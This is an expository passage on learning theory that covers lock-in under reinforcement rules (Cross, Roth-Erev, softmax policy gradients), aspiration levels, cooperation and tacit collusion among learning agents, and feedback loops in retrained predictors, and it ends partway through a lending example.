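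Later studies have found the same trap. In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 174 participants played a three-feature version in which friendly bees earned them 1 point and dangerous ones lost them 3. After 64 trials, 34.5% were using the full rule, 32.2% were using a one-feature rule, and the rest followed neither. More practice alone rarely helps. In an earlier study that Hayes and colleagues cite, fewer than 5% of people who fell into the trap early escaped when given many more trials. Age may matter, since Liquin and Gopnik found that four- and five-year-olds explored more than adults in a similar task and were less likely to get trapped.

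Watching a player who used the full rule did help some trapped participants. Hayes and colleagues showed participants 32 decisions by a simulated player, without the outcomes, and then let them play another 64 trials. Nearly 40% of the trapped participants who watched a player with the full rule adopted it, while 93% of those who watched a player with their own one-feature rule kept that rule.

A second experiment, with 150 participants, makes it less likely that they were copying what they saw. Trapped participants watched a player who followed the other one-feature rule, for example by using body pattern instead of legs. That rule is just as poor, but it involves harvesting from some friendly bees that the participant had been avoiding. About 30% then discovered the full rule, which nobody had shown them. Participants who watched the other rule harvested from 58% of hives on average, compared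 with 51% for those who watched their own rule.

Bad examples did little harm to participants who already knew the full rule. In the first experiment, all of them kept that rule after watching a player with a one-feature rule. They had already collected honey from the bees that this player avoided.

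## Reinforcing choice probabilities, with and without an aspiration level

Like a greedy agent, an agent that keeps a probability for each act and chooses at random can stop trying an act for good. None of its probabilities ever falls to exactly zero, but one can shrink so fast that the agent never draws that act again. Whether this can happen depends on the size of the steps the agent takes when it updates its probabilities.

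### Constant steps

The economist John Cross proposed one of the simplest rules of this kind in 1973, building on the work of Bush and Mosteller. If the agent chose an act with probability p and received a payoff u, the act's new probability is

p + αu(1 − p),

where α is the step size and αu lies between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the probabilities of all other acts by 1 − αu, so that the total stays at one. The rule has no aspiration level, so a positive payoff reinforces the chosen act even if another act would have paid more.

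On average, the agent still moves in the right direction. With two acts whose mean payoffs are μ₁ and μ₂, and with p the probability of the first, the expected change in p is

α p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂),

which is positive whenever the first act is better. A single run can go the other way, though. Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5 and the worse act always gives αu = 0.5. Each time the agent chooses the worse act, the better act's probability halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. The chance that the agent chooses the worse act in every period is therefore

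1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

The better act's payoff doesn't appear in this product, because an agent that never tries the act never receives it. With αu = 0.1, the better act's probability falls by a tenth each period, and the chance of never trying it drops to 0.3%. The risk of lock-in is higher than both figures, because some agents try the better act a few times before they stop choosing it.

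Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, studied this rule for payoffs of 1 or 0. They imagine two traders managing a fund. Each day the investors check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If that trader did outstandingly well, the investors give them a fraction α of the money the other trader manages. Otherwise they change nothing. With a constant α and different success rates, one trader ends up with the whole fund, and there is always a positive probability that it is the one with the lower success rate.

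This probability goes to zero as α does. Lamberton and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on it. If the success rates are 0.7 and 0.5 and the traders start with equal shares, the upper bound on the chance of ending with the worse trader is 7% for α = 0.01 and 0.7% for α = 0.001. The lower bound is 6% for α = 0.5 but only about one in a million for α = 0.1. The two bounds are far apart, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

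With a small step size of α = 0.01, an agent whose choice probabilities changed by exactly the expected amount each period would need about 2,300 periods to raise the better act's probability from 50% to 99%.

### Steps that shrink

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev popularized a different rule in the 1990s. The agent keeps a positive weight q for each act, chooses each act with a probability equal to its share of the total weight Q, and adds every payoff to the weight of the act that produced it. After a payoff u, the chosen act's probability is

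(q + u)/(Q + u) = p + [u/(Q + u)](1 − p).

This is the Cross rule with a step size of 1/(Q + u), which shrinks as payoffs accumulate.

Suppose there are two acts with starting weights of 1, and the worse one always pays 1. The chance that the agent chooses the worse act in all of the first n periods is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(n + 1). This chance is 1% after 99 periods and tends to zero as n grows, so the agent is certain to try the better act eventually.

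If the better act's probabilities during such a run have a finite sum, the agent has a positive chance of never drawing that act. Under the Cross rule with αu = 0.5, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, whereas under the Roth-Erev rule it is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

This alone doesn't prove that the agent learns to choose well, since each trial of the better act might move the probabilities too little. W. Brian Arthur (1993) and Aldo Rustichini (1999) each published a proof that an agent of this type converges to the best act. Hopkins and Posch (2003) argue in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that these conclusions were essentially correct, but that the proofs relied on theorems that don't apply.

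Rustichini's proof used a theorem about processes whose expected motion leads to the same point from every start. Here the expected motion leads to the best act from every start except p = 0, where the agent never tries that act and so p stays at 0. Arthur's proof used Robin Pemantle's theorem that random noise moves a process away from any unstable resting point. There is no noise at p = 0, because the agent's choice is certain.

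Arthur's own version of the rule shows that the gap was real. The agent rescales its weights each period so that they add up to C times the number of the period. Hopkins and Posch cite a result by Posch that, for acts that pay 2 and 1, the agent can converge to the worse act if C is below 1, although its expected motion always favors the better one. With C = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the probability of choosing the better act is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on for as long as the agent keeps choosing the worse one. These probabilities add up to 1, and the agent has a 30% chance of never trying the better act, even though its steps shrink in every period.

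Alan Beggs proved in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (2005) that a single agent using the Roth-Erev rule can't converge to a suboptimal act. He also analyzed players who learn against each other. Hopkins and Posch then extended the single-agent result to a wide class of games. Their theorem assumes that all starting weights are positive and that payoffs stay between two positive numbers. Statisticians had reached the single-agent result separately for clinical trials. In a design from 1998, the doctor draws a ball from an urn to pick each patient's treatment, and adds another ball of the same color if the treatment succeeds. This is the Roth-Erev rule with payoffs of 1 and 0, and in the limit only the treatment with the highest success rate remains in use.

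Lamberton and colleagues determined how fast the steps must shrink when they follow a fixed schedule. Let the step in period n be C/(n + C), and let the worse act succeed with probability s. The agent is certain to converge to the better act if C is at most 1/s. It can fail if C is larger, because during a long run of choosing the worse act, the better act's probability shrinks roughly like 1/n^(Cs), which has a finite sum over n when Cs exceeds 1. Since s can't exceed 1, C = 1 is always safe. Steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n, such as those proportional to 1/√n, always leave some risk of failure.

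The safe rules can be extremely slow. With mean payoffs of 0.7 and 0.5, the total weight under the Roth-Erev rule soon grows by 0.6 or 0.7 per period, and each tenfold increase in the number of periods only about doubles the odds of choosing the better act. An agent at even odds after ten periods would need tens of millions of periods to reach 99 to 1. The Cross agent with α = 0.01 may never reach those odds, but if it does, it takes about 2,300 periods.

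If two acts are equally good, the Roth-Erev agent may never develop a clear preference. When both acts always give a payoff of 1 and start with weights of 1, the rule is equivalent to Pólya's urn, and the long-run share of choices that go to each act is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Under the Cross rule with a constant step, the agent ends up choosing one of the two acts exclusively. Under either rule, the agent loses no payoff, but two identical agents could end up with very different habits.

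### Subtracting an aspiration level

Under the Cross rule, the zero point of the payoff scale matters, as it did for the cumulative score. If two acts always give payoffs of 0.7 and 0.5, each becomes more likely whenever the agent chooses it. Subtracting 0.5 from both payoffs gives the worse act a payoff of 0, so its probability never rises and the agent cannot lock in on it.

An agent with an aspiration level H itself subtracts H from each payoff u. When u is above H, the chosen act's probability p rises by α(u − H)(1 − p). When u is below H, p falls by α(H − u)p, and if there are only two acts, the other act's probability rises by the same amount. Payoffs below H need a separate formula because the first one could make a small probability negative.

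A high H leaves this agent dissatisfied with everything, like the diner whose aspirations exceeded every restaurant. Suppose two acts always pay 0.8 and 0.6, and H is 1. With small steps, the agent's probability of choosing the better act settles where the expected losses of the two acts balance:

0.2 p² = 0.4 (1 − p)².

The solution is p = 0.59, whereas an agent with the cumulative score would choose the better act two-thirds of the time. If H then moves toward the payoffs the agent receives, it drops below 0.8. Now only the better act satisfies the agent, so p rises toward 1.

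Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, showed that adjusting the aspiration level H toward experienced payoffs can keep the agent from being dissatisfied with even its best act. But they also found that this adjustment creates persistent errors, which they describe as probability matching.

Rivas (2013), in *Probability matching and reinforcement learning*, defines probability matching as choosing an act with a frequency equal to the probability that it is the best choice. Suppose one of two lights comes on each period, the left one 70% of the time, and the agent earns 1 for guessing correctly and 0 otherwise. Always guessing left earns 0.7 on average. A matcher guesses left 70% of the time and earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Psychologists and experimental economists have repeatedly observed people probability matching.

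With H = 0.5, the aspiration rule produces exact matching. A correct guess raises the probability of repeating it by 0.5α times the probability of the other guess, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.5α times its own probability. So whichever guess the agent makes, p rises by 0.5α(1 − p) if the left light comes on, and falls by 0.5αp if the right one does. The expected change is

0.5α [0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p] = 0.5α (0.7 − p),

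which is zero at p = 0.7.

If H adjusts slowly toward the average payoff, it settles at about 0.57 and the agent guesses left 68% of the time. The table compares this with other values of H, assuming small steps.

| H | Long-run share of guessing left | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Cross rule) | 1 or 0, depending on luck | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.57 (where adjustment leads) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
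| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Adjusting H downward from 1 improves the agent's choices, which fits the first half of Börgers and Sarin's result, but adjusting it upward from 0.1 makes them worse. A low but positive H works best here because it lets the agent abandon the wrong act after failures without reacting much to occasional failures of the right one.

With the cumulative score, H = 0.5 would have led the agent to the best act, because a long record of success can outweigh a failure. The probability-based agent keeps no such record. Once it is nearly certain to guess left, p is close to 1, so another success can hardly raise it, but a failure lowers it by a full step. The agent therefore keeps drifting away from the best act.

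Observing the payoffs of unchosen acts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Rivas proves that even with this information, no rule in a class he calls quasi-linear leads to optimal behavior in every environment. By contrast, an agent that sums its cases finds the best act at any H if it sees all the payoffs.

### Baselines in policy-gradient methods

Computer scientists use a related family of rules called policy-gradient methods. Instead of changing the probabilities directly, the agent changes scores that determine them. With two acts, a single score θ is enough, and the probability of the first act is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This is the softmax form that Alice used to choose her wines. After a payoff u from the first act, θ rises by

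α(u − b)(1 − p),

and after a payoff u from the second act, it falls by α(u − b)p. The number b is called the baseline. It occupies the place of H in the formula. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an act whose payoff exceeded b, and less likely to repeat one whose payoff fell short.

But a baseline doesn't cause probability matching. The expected change in θ is

α p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂),

in which b has canceled out. When p is close to 1, a payoff below the baseline has hardly any effect, because its effect is proportional to 1 − p. In the aspiration rule, the effect of a disappointing payoff was proportional to p. Since b doesn't change the average direction of learning, researchers long treated it as a way to reduce the noise in the updates.

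Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the baseline can also decide whether the agent finds the best act at all. Their proofs concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes to θ where the probabilities respond weakly to it. After a payoff from the first act, θ rises by α(u − b)/p. For small steps, this changes p by about

α(u − b)(1 − p),

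which is the Cross rule with payoffs measured from b. It carries a similar risk. If the worse act's payoff is always 1 above the baseline, α is 0.5 and the agent starts at p = 0.5, the agent has a 24% chance of choosing the worse act in every period. Under the Cross rule the figure was 29%.

In Chung and colleagues' two-act example, one act always yields 1 and the other always yields 0. They prove that for any fixed b below 0, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse act forever. In simulations with b = −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs locked in on the worse act, depending on the step size, with more lock-in at larger steps. A fixed b between 0 and 1 prevents this, since each payoff of 1 then makes the better act more likely and each payoff of 0 makes the worse one less likely.

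To separate this effect from noise, they took the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates and raised or lowered it by the same amount. Both changes increase the variance equally, but only lowering the baseline encourages lock-in. In the two-act example, the minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p. It is close to 1 when the agent has nearly settled on the worse act, so lowering it by more than 1 puts it below that act's payoff of 0. They proved that lock-in then becomes possible, and that the agent converges to the better act if the shift is less than 1 in either direction.

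With three acts, the minimum-variance baseline can cause lock-in. Chung and colleagues used acts that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the agent with a probability of less than 1% on the best one. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline converged to the act paying 0.7. The baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case the second-best act becomes more likely each time the agent chooses it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best act with probability one, although its updates are noisier. A case-based agent's fixed aspiration level had to lie in the same interval.

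An agent rarely knows where that interval is. A common choice is the value baseline, the mean payoff of the agent's current mixture of acts, which amounts to a realistic aspiration level. Jincheng Mei and colleagues prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) that the natural policy gradient converges to a best act with this baseline, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. As an agent settles on an act, the baseline approaches that act's payoff, so each further repetition changes the choice probabilities less. Lower variance can't explain the result, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

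Realism alone could leave a case-based agent stuck on a poor act. The policy-gradient agent always has some chance of drawing a better act, and the value baseline keeps that chance from vanishing too fast. The baseline also includes the payoffs of acts the agent might choose but hasn't chosen lately. An agent that must estimate the baseline from its own payoffs starts without that information.

The other remedy is to choose acts using different probabilities from the ones being learned. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient then converges to the best act with any bounded baseline, provided that payoffs are bounded and there is a single best act. Every act must also keep a minimum probability that shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, and the agent must give extra weight to rarely tried acts to correct for how seldom they are chosen. This deliberate exploration makes the choice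 of baseline less important.

Another test of baselines used a simulated 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. Two nearby rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held one worth 1. Agents with low baselines became predictable sooner and often got stuck. Those with the lowest baseline failed to reach any goal in time. Agents with high baselines earned more but kept choosing somewhat at random, so they didn't fully converge to the best route.

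### Why the plain gradient keeps trying other acts

The plain softmax gradient takes smaller steps than the natural variant and behaves more like the Roth-Erev rule. Suppose the baseline is zero and the agent keeps choosing the worse act, which always pays u. Each repetition changes the score by αu times the probability of the better act, so the changes get smaller as that probability falls. After t repetitions, the probability is roughly 1/(αut).

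| Rule | Better act's probability after t choices of the worse act | Can the agent miss the better act forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, constant step | shrinks by a constant factor each period | yes |
| Natural gradient, baseline below the worse payoff | shrinks by a nearly constant factor each period | yes |
| Roth-Erev | proportional to 1/t | no |
| Plain softmax gradient | proportional to 1/t | no |

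*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), also by Mei and colleagues, generalizes this comparison. Its "committal rate" measures how fast an act's probability approaches 1 if the agent chooses nothing else, so a rate of 2 means that the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t². Mei and colleagues prove that an agent is certain to converge to the best act only if its committal rate for every suboptimal act is at most 1. The threshold is 1 because, as before, the sum of 1/t is infinite while the sum of 1/t² is finite.

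Slow commitment is necessary for convergence but does not by itself prove it. For the plain softmax gradient, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) later proved convergence to a best act with a small constant step size that depends on the problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant step size. That fits earlier experiments in which softmax agents learned even with a step size of 2¹⁴ (16,384). *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) describes the result as covering problems with a single best act.

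*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result to agents that score acts by shared features, if the features meet certain conditions. The conditions matter because these agents, like those with a similarity function, generalize from one act to another.

Even when convergence is certain, it can be extremely slow. Suppose the worse act always pays 1, the step size is 10 and the agent starts at even odds. If the agent chooses the worse act first, the better act's probability immediately falls from 50% to 0.7%. The agent then has about a one-in-three chance of not trying the better act during the next million periods. The probability that it still hasn't tried the better act after T periods shrinks only like T^(−0.1), so expected regret grows at least as fast as T^0.9. Chung and colleagues saw something similar in their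 two-act example with a negative baseline. They proved that the plain gradient converges to the better act, but in simulations it could remain near the worse one.

Researchers have therefore studied which step sizes keep regret low. The limit is strict when payoffs are random. As *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) reports, Baudry and colleagues showed in 2025 that logarithmic regret can fail when the step size exceeds the difference between the two highest means, so with means of 0.51 and 0.49, the step size could be at most 0.02. They also found a small flaw in an earlier argument that very small steps give logarithmic regret. According to *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, correcting it probably weakens the guarantee somewhat, to regret that grows like a power of the logarithm.

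More acts seem to require smaller steps. Baudry and colleagues conjectured that the largest safe step size is inversely proportional to the number of acts. They had proved logarithmic regret for steps of that order when all suboptimal acts have the same mean. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a matching threshold.

These limits again depend on a quantity that the agent doesn't know. With a very small step size it learns slowly, and with a larger one it risks a long stay on the wrong act. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* suggests starting with small steps and increasing them over time, because once the best act has a large lead, large steps are unlikely to reverse it. This is the opposite of the schedule that protects the Cross rule. The softmax gradient shrinks as the agent commits to an act, so large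 steps are risky mainly early on.

### Forgetting old payoffs

The Roth-Erev agent never forgets a payoff, so each new payoff changes its choice probabilities less and less. *Reinforcement with Fading Memories* (2019) studies an agent whose memories disappear at a constant rate. The agent chooses each act with a probability proportional to the payoffs it remembers from that act, but every act keeps a small minimum weight. The long-run result depends heavily on how often the agent makes a new choice compared with how fast it forgets.

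Suppose two acts produce payoffs at rates of 0.7 and 0.5 while the agent is using them, and the minimum weight on the same scale is 0.1. If the agent chooses rarely, it remembers only its current act by the time it chooses again. It switches away from the better act with probability 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, and from the worse one with probability 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%, so it spends only 57% of its time on the better act. If it makes many choices before a memory fades, it remembers payoffs from both acts and can compare them. The better act's share then grows and settles at about 86%. With a smaller minimum weight, the better act's share approaches 100% if the agent chooses often but stays below 60% if it chooses rarely.

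Forgetting helps if the payoffs change. A Roth-Erev agent with a million remembered payoffs would take a very long time to respond, whereas the fading-memory agent approaches its new long-run behavior exponentially fast in the approximation for large memory spans. The paper suggests that the fading-memory rule could suit changing environments, although its theorems cover only constant payoff rates.

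An agent with a short memory may also never lose its initial bias. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, analyzes agents that remember only their last k experiences. Their choice probabilities combine the initial bias with what they have learned, in a way that can make their preferences inconsistent. Such an agent may prefer lottery A to B and B to C, but C to A. Giffin and Lillethun (2025) also study this kind of agent in *Long-run choice anomalies in reinforcement learning with bounded memory*.

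Limited memory can have similar effects on agents that form beliefs instead of reinforcing acts. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) studies agents who recall a random subset of their experiences each time they choose. The agents' choices can remain random in the long run, because different memories can favor different acts. The agents also respond too little to large samples, because additional experience is of limited use when they will recall only part of it.

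## Several aspiration-based learners at once

The agents described so far face payoffs that don't depend on what other agents are learning. When two learners affect each other's payoffs, an act no longer has a fixed mean payoff, and an agent's record of the act may reflect how its opponent used to behave.

Suppose the owners of two neighboring restaurants decide each week whether to keep their prices high or undercut each other. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep prices high and 1 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, that owner gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping prices high is called cooperating and undercutting is called defecting. An owner gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

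Neither owner can find this out alone. If one tries cooperating while the other defects, the cooperator gets 0, so cooperation looks worse than joint defection, which gives 1. They see the payoff of 3 only if both cooperate in the same week. If each independently tries cooperating in one week out of a hundred, that happens about once in 10,000 weeks.

More feedback would not help these owners, although it did help a single agent that sums its cases. An owner who also learned the payoff of the act they didn't choose would see that defecting yields 1 more than cooperating every week, so both owners would soon defect forever. These learners can come to cooperate only because they don't see what they could have gained by defecting.

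### Which outcomes satisfy both players

Suppose each owner keeps the current act after a payoff of at least H, and otherwise switches with probability one half.

| H | Outcomes that satisfy both owners | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | joint cooperation and joint defection | whichever comes first |
| 2 | joint cooperation | joint cooperation |
| 3.5 | none | switching forever |

With H at 2, joint defection disappoints both owners. In a quarter of cases both switch at once and reach joint cooperation. If only one switches, that owner gets 0, eventually goes back to defecting, and the search starts over. Reaching joint cooperation takes eight weeks on average. An owner who later defects gets 4 for a while, but the neighbor gets 0 and soon defects too, which leaves both with 1 and starts another search.

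With H at 0.5, a payoff of 1 is good enough, so joint defection sustains itself. The owners may never find out that they could each have received 3.

### Aspirations that follow experience

In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) let aspirations change during the game. Each player switches acts only after a payoff below their aspiration level, H, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. H adjusts to the player's own payoffs and occasionally receives a small random shock. Karandikar and colleagues prove that if H adjusts slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

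Without shocks, two owners who have defected for long enough would both have an H of 1 and no reason to change. Suppose a shock raises one owner's H to 1.2. That owner is now dissatisfied, tries cooperating and gets 0, while the neighbor gets 4. If H moves 1% of the way toward each new payoff, the neighbor's H rises to 1.03. When both next defect, the payoff of 1 disappoints them both. If they happen to switch in the same week, they get 3 each, and their aspirations start to climb toward 3.

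A shock can also disrupt joint cooperation, but the owners then have aspirations near 3 and are very dissatisfied with a payoff of 1. They settle on joint defection only if their aspirations sink to about 1 before they cooperate in the same week, and slow adjustment gives them more time to do so. Suppose the probability of switching is a quarter of the shortfall, and both owners start defecting with H at 3. If H moves halfway toward the payoff each week, each owner's probability of switching is 1/2 in the first week, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and there is an 8% chance that neither ever switches. If H moves only 1% of the way each week, it takes 69 weeks to fall halfway to 1, and the chance that neither ever switches is practically zero.

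The shocks play much the same role as the occasional pushes in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but they continue at a constant rate instead of becoming rarer over time, so some defection remains.

The result also depends on how aspirations change. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, studied players who hold H fixed over many plays and then revise it toward their average payoff. Their model also includes small random disturbances, but both joint cooperation and joint defection can last in the prisoner's dilemma, and initial aspirations help determine which one the players reach. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) reports mutual cooperation over a wide range of settings in a related model that reinforces choice probabilities and also adjusts aspirations slowly. According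 to its review of earlier work, pairs of learners often end up defecting unless the learning rule is carefully designed.

### Case-based players with a common interest

Cooperation should be easier in games of mutual interests, where one outcome is best for every player. Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, applied case-based decision theory to these games. He proved that players reach the best outcome with probability close to one if their initial aspirations are high enough and they sometimes "tremble", departing at random from their rule. In his simulations, the exact form of the trembles made little difference.

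Suppose two friends each choose a restaurant without being able to call each other. Each gets 8 if they meet at the pizzeria, 6 if they meet at the noodle bar, and 0 if they miss each other. Both choose by the cumulative score and use the realistic adjustment rule. If they first meet at the noodle bar, they fare as a single agent would: with a low initial H they never try the pizzeria, and with a high enough one they soon try it together and end up there for good.

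High initial aspirations aren't enough for the friends to meet if they begin at different restaurants. Each gets 0 and switches, so they miss each other again. Both restaurants then have equal scores, and if each friend breaks the tie by returning to where they started, they miss each other a third time. They can continue like this indefinitely, since each follows the same rule one step out of phase. An occasional random choice breaks the pattern.

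Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem about a high starting aspiration level, Pazgal's result leaves some probability of failure and requires a starting level that depends on the game. Crandall and Goodrich similarly show that another satisficing algorithm is likely to find nearly efficient outcomes against copies of itself in most of the games they consider, but only with appropriate parameters.

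### Lasting a long time and lasting forever

In a 2002 model by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, each player keeps choice probabilities, has a fixed H, and uses the aspiration rule from the previous section. Each payoff's difference from H is rescaled so that the largest possible difference has size 1. For the restaurant owners with H at 2, joint cooperation counts as +0.5, joint defection as −0.5, defecting against a cooperator as +1, and cooperating against a defector as −1.

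If both owners cooperate with probability p and the learning rate is l, the expected change in p is

l (1 − p) [0.5 (1 − p)² − 1.5 p²].

This is zero at p = 1 and at p ≈ 0.37. Around 0.37, the owners' disappointments roughly balance their successes, and any small drift tends to correct itself. Macy and Flache call this a self-correcting equilibrium. The owners jointly cooperate only 13% of the time there and earn about 1.73 on average, so they remain dissatisfied. At p = 1, both are satisfied and neither ever changes, which makes it a self-reinforcing equilibrium.

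On average, the players' probabilities of cooperating drift toward 0.37 from every other starting point. Yet Macy and Flache found that in some experiments every simulated pair locked in on joint cooperation. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. Each round of joint cooperation makes the next more likely, so a long run can continue forever, much as luck can lock a single agent in on a poor act. If both players cooperate with probability 0.9 and the learning rate l is 0.5, there is a 44% chance that neither defects again. Their probabilities never reach exactly 1 in the model, so when a simulated pair's do, the cause is something like a rounding error.

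Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) proved in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* that most systems of this type eventually converge to a self-reinforcing equilibrium if there is one. With H between 1 and 3, the system converges to joint cooperation with probability one. The proof does not require adjusting aspirations or random shocks.

The time pairs take to settle into cooperation depends on the learning rate, l. With l = 0.5 and both owners starting at even odds, nearly all simulated pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 periods. With l = 1/16, the owners' probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 periods. To escape this level, a pair needs a long run of joint cooperation. If both owners are at 0.37, the chance that an endless run of joint cooperation starts immediately is about 0.15% with l = 0.5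 and roughly one in 10²² with l = 1/16.

Izquierdo and colleagues therefore distinguish the "long run", in which players linger near the first equilibrium they reach, from the "ultralong run", in which the limit theorem describes their behavior. When learning is slow, a pair can spend any realistic length of time in a pattern that will end according to the theorem. Slow learning protected a single agent using the Cross rule from lock-in on the worse act, but here it keeps the players away from the outcome that would be best for both.

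Occasional mistakes also change which outcomes last. At l = 0.5, if one member of a pair that almost always cooperates defects by accident, each member's probability of cooperating falls to about 0.5, because the defector's payoff of 4 encourages more defection and the cooperator's payoff of 0 discourages cooperation. In simulations with one mistake per thousand choices, pairs repeatedly stopped cooperating and later resumed. At l = 0.25, they usually took many periods to resume.

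With H at 0.5, mistakes can reverse the result. Without mistakes, if both owners start at 0.9 and l is 0.5, about 70% of pairs settle on joint cooperation and 30% on joint defection. The simulations suggest that with rare mistakes, only joint defection survives in the long run. A single defection disrupts joint cooperation, but if one of two defectors cooperates, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 4, which makes both more likely to defect.

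Random mistakes thus undermine cooperation in this model, while random shocks to aspirations support it in Karandikar and colleagues' model. Karandikar and colleagues also let H adjust, and their players tend to repeat their latest act. Macy and Flache's players have no such inertia, so the theorems that assume it don't apply to them, as Izquierdo and colleagues point out.

### When aspirations follow everyone else's payoffs

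An H based only on an agent's own payoffs can sink to the level of a poor outcome. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, instead ties H to the average profit across an economy of many identical markets with two firms each. A firm that earns less than the average over a long period risks bankruptcy, a takeover or the replacement of its managers, so in the long run its H must be at least as high as the average. The firm keeps its current act if its profit is at least H and experiments otherwise.

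Suppose every market is a pair of restaurants with the payoffs above. A firm earns 3 on average in a market where both cooperate, 2 where only one does and 1 where both defect. Unless both firms defect in every market, the overall average is above 1, so every pair of defectors is dissatisfied. In a market where only one firm cooperates, that firm gets 0 and experiments. Only pairs of cooperators are always satisfied, because no market can average more than 3. If dissatisfied firms choose between the two acts at random, a pair of defectors takes eight periods on average to reach joint cooperation, as in the earlier example.

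Dixon proves a general version of this argument. If some markets reach the outcome with the highest joint profit, the share of markets at that outcome tends to one. H can equal the current average instead of adjusting slowly, and other markets' profits keep it high without random shocks. But experiments must be random enough that every act keeps at least a minimum probability. If firms always experimented with the best reply to their rival's current act, dissatisfied cooperators would become defectors and no defecting market would ever change.

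The firms escape lock-in this way, but their customers are worse off. In another of Dixon's examples, two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If each firm chooses the best reply to the other's output, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If they maximize joint profit, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8, and the price rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Consumer surplus, the value customers receive beyond what they pay, drops from about 0.22 to 0.125, a loss three and a half times the firms' combined gain.

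Dixon simulated this market with 21 possible outputs. While average profit was below 1/9, firms producing 1/3 were satisfied, and at first more markets settled at that output than at the collusive one. Once the average passed 1/9, those firms began to experiment and their profits temporarily fell, but the economy moved toward full collusion. No firm had to communicate with its rival or know that it had one.

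The theorem depends on whom firms compare themselves with. Dixon contrasts it with a 1997 model by Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which firms imitate competitors in their own market. Firms that produce more than their rivals also earn more, so output rises until the market is fully competitive. Differences in cost can also disrupt collusion. If one restaurant in each pair earned 0.5 less than its rival in every situation, it would get 2.5 under full collusion, below the average of 2.75, and would start experimenting. Collusion can still last if the less efficient firms accept somewhat lower profits.

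Pricing algorithms can also learn to collude without aspiration levels. *Learned Collusion* (2023) cites findings that Q-learning programs can sustain collusion with some payoffs and favorable initial conditions. *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) shows that several other learning rules can lead to a wide range of outcomes in repeated games, including collusive ones. Dolgopolov reports in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* that collusion is possible even when the algorithms and their designers observe only their own payoffs.

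## Predictors retrained on the outcomes of their own decisions

A pricing algorithm learns about a price by charging it. Many other programs make predictions about people or places, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a bank or public agency acts on those predictions. Developers then record the outcomes and retrain the predictor by fitting it again to the updated record. Such a system chooses from past cases, so the theorems about case-based agents might seem to apply to it.

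*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several ways a predictor can affect its own training data. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions determine which outcomes enter the record, as when a lender's data include only approved loans. In an outcome feedback loop, which can also occur in lending, the decisions change the outcomes themselves.

### Refused applicants leave no record

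Suppose a bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. Lending is then profitable if the chance of repayment is above 75%. The bank estimates this chance separately for two groups of applicants and lends to a group whenever its estimate is at least 75%. The true repayment rates are 90% in group A and 80% in group B, so the bank should lend to both.

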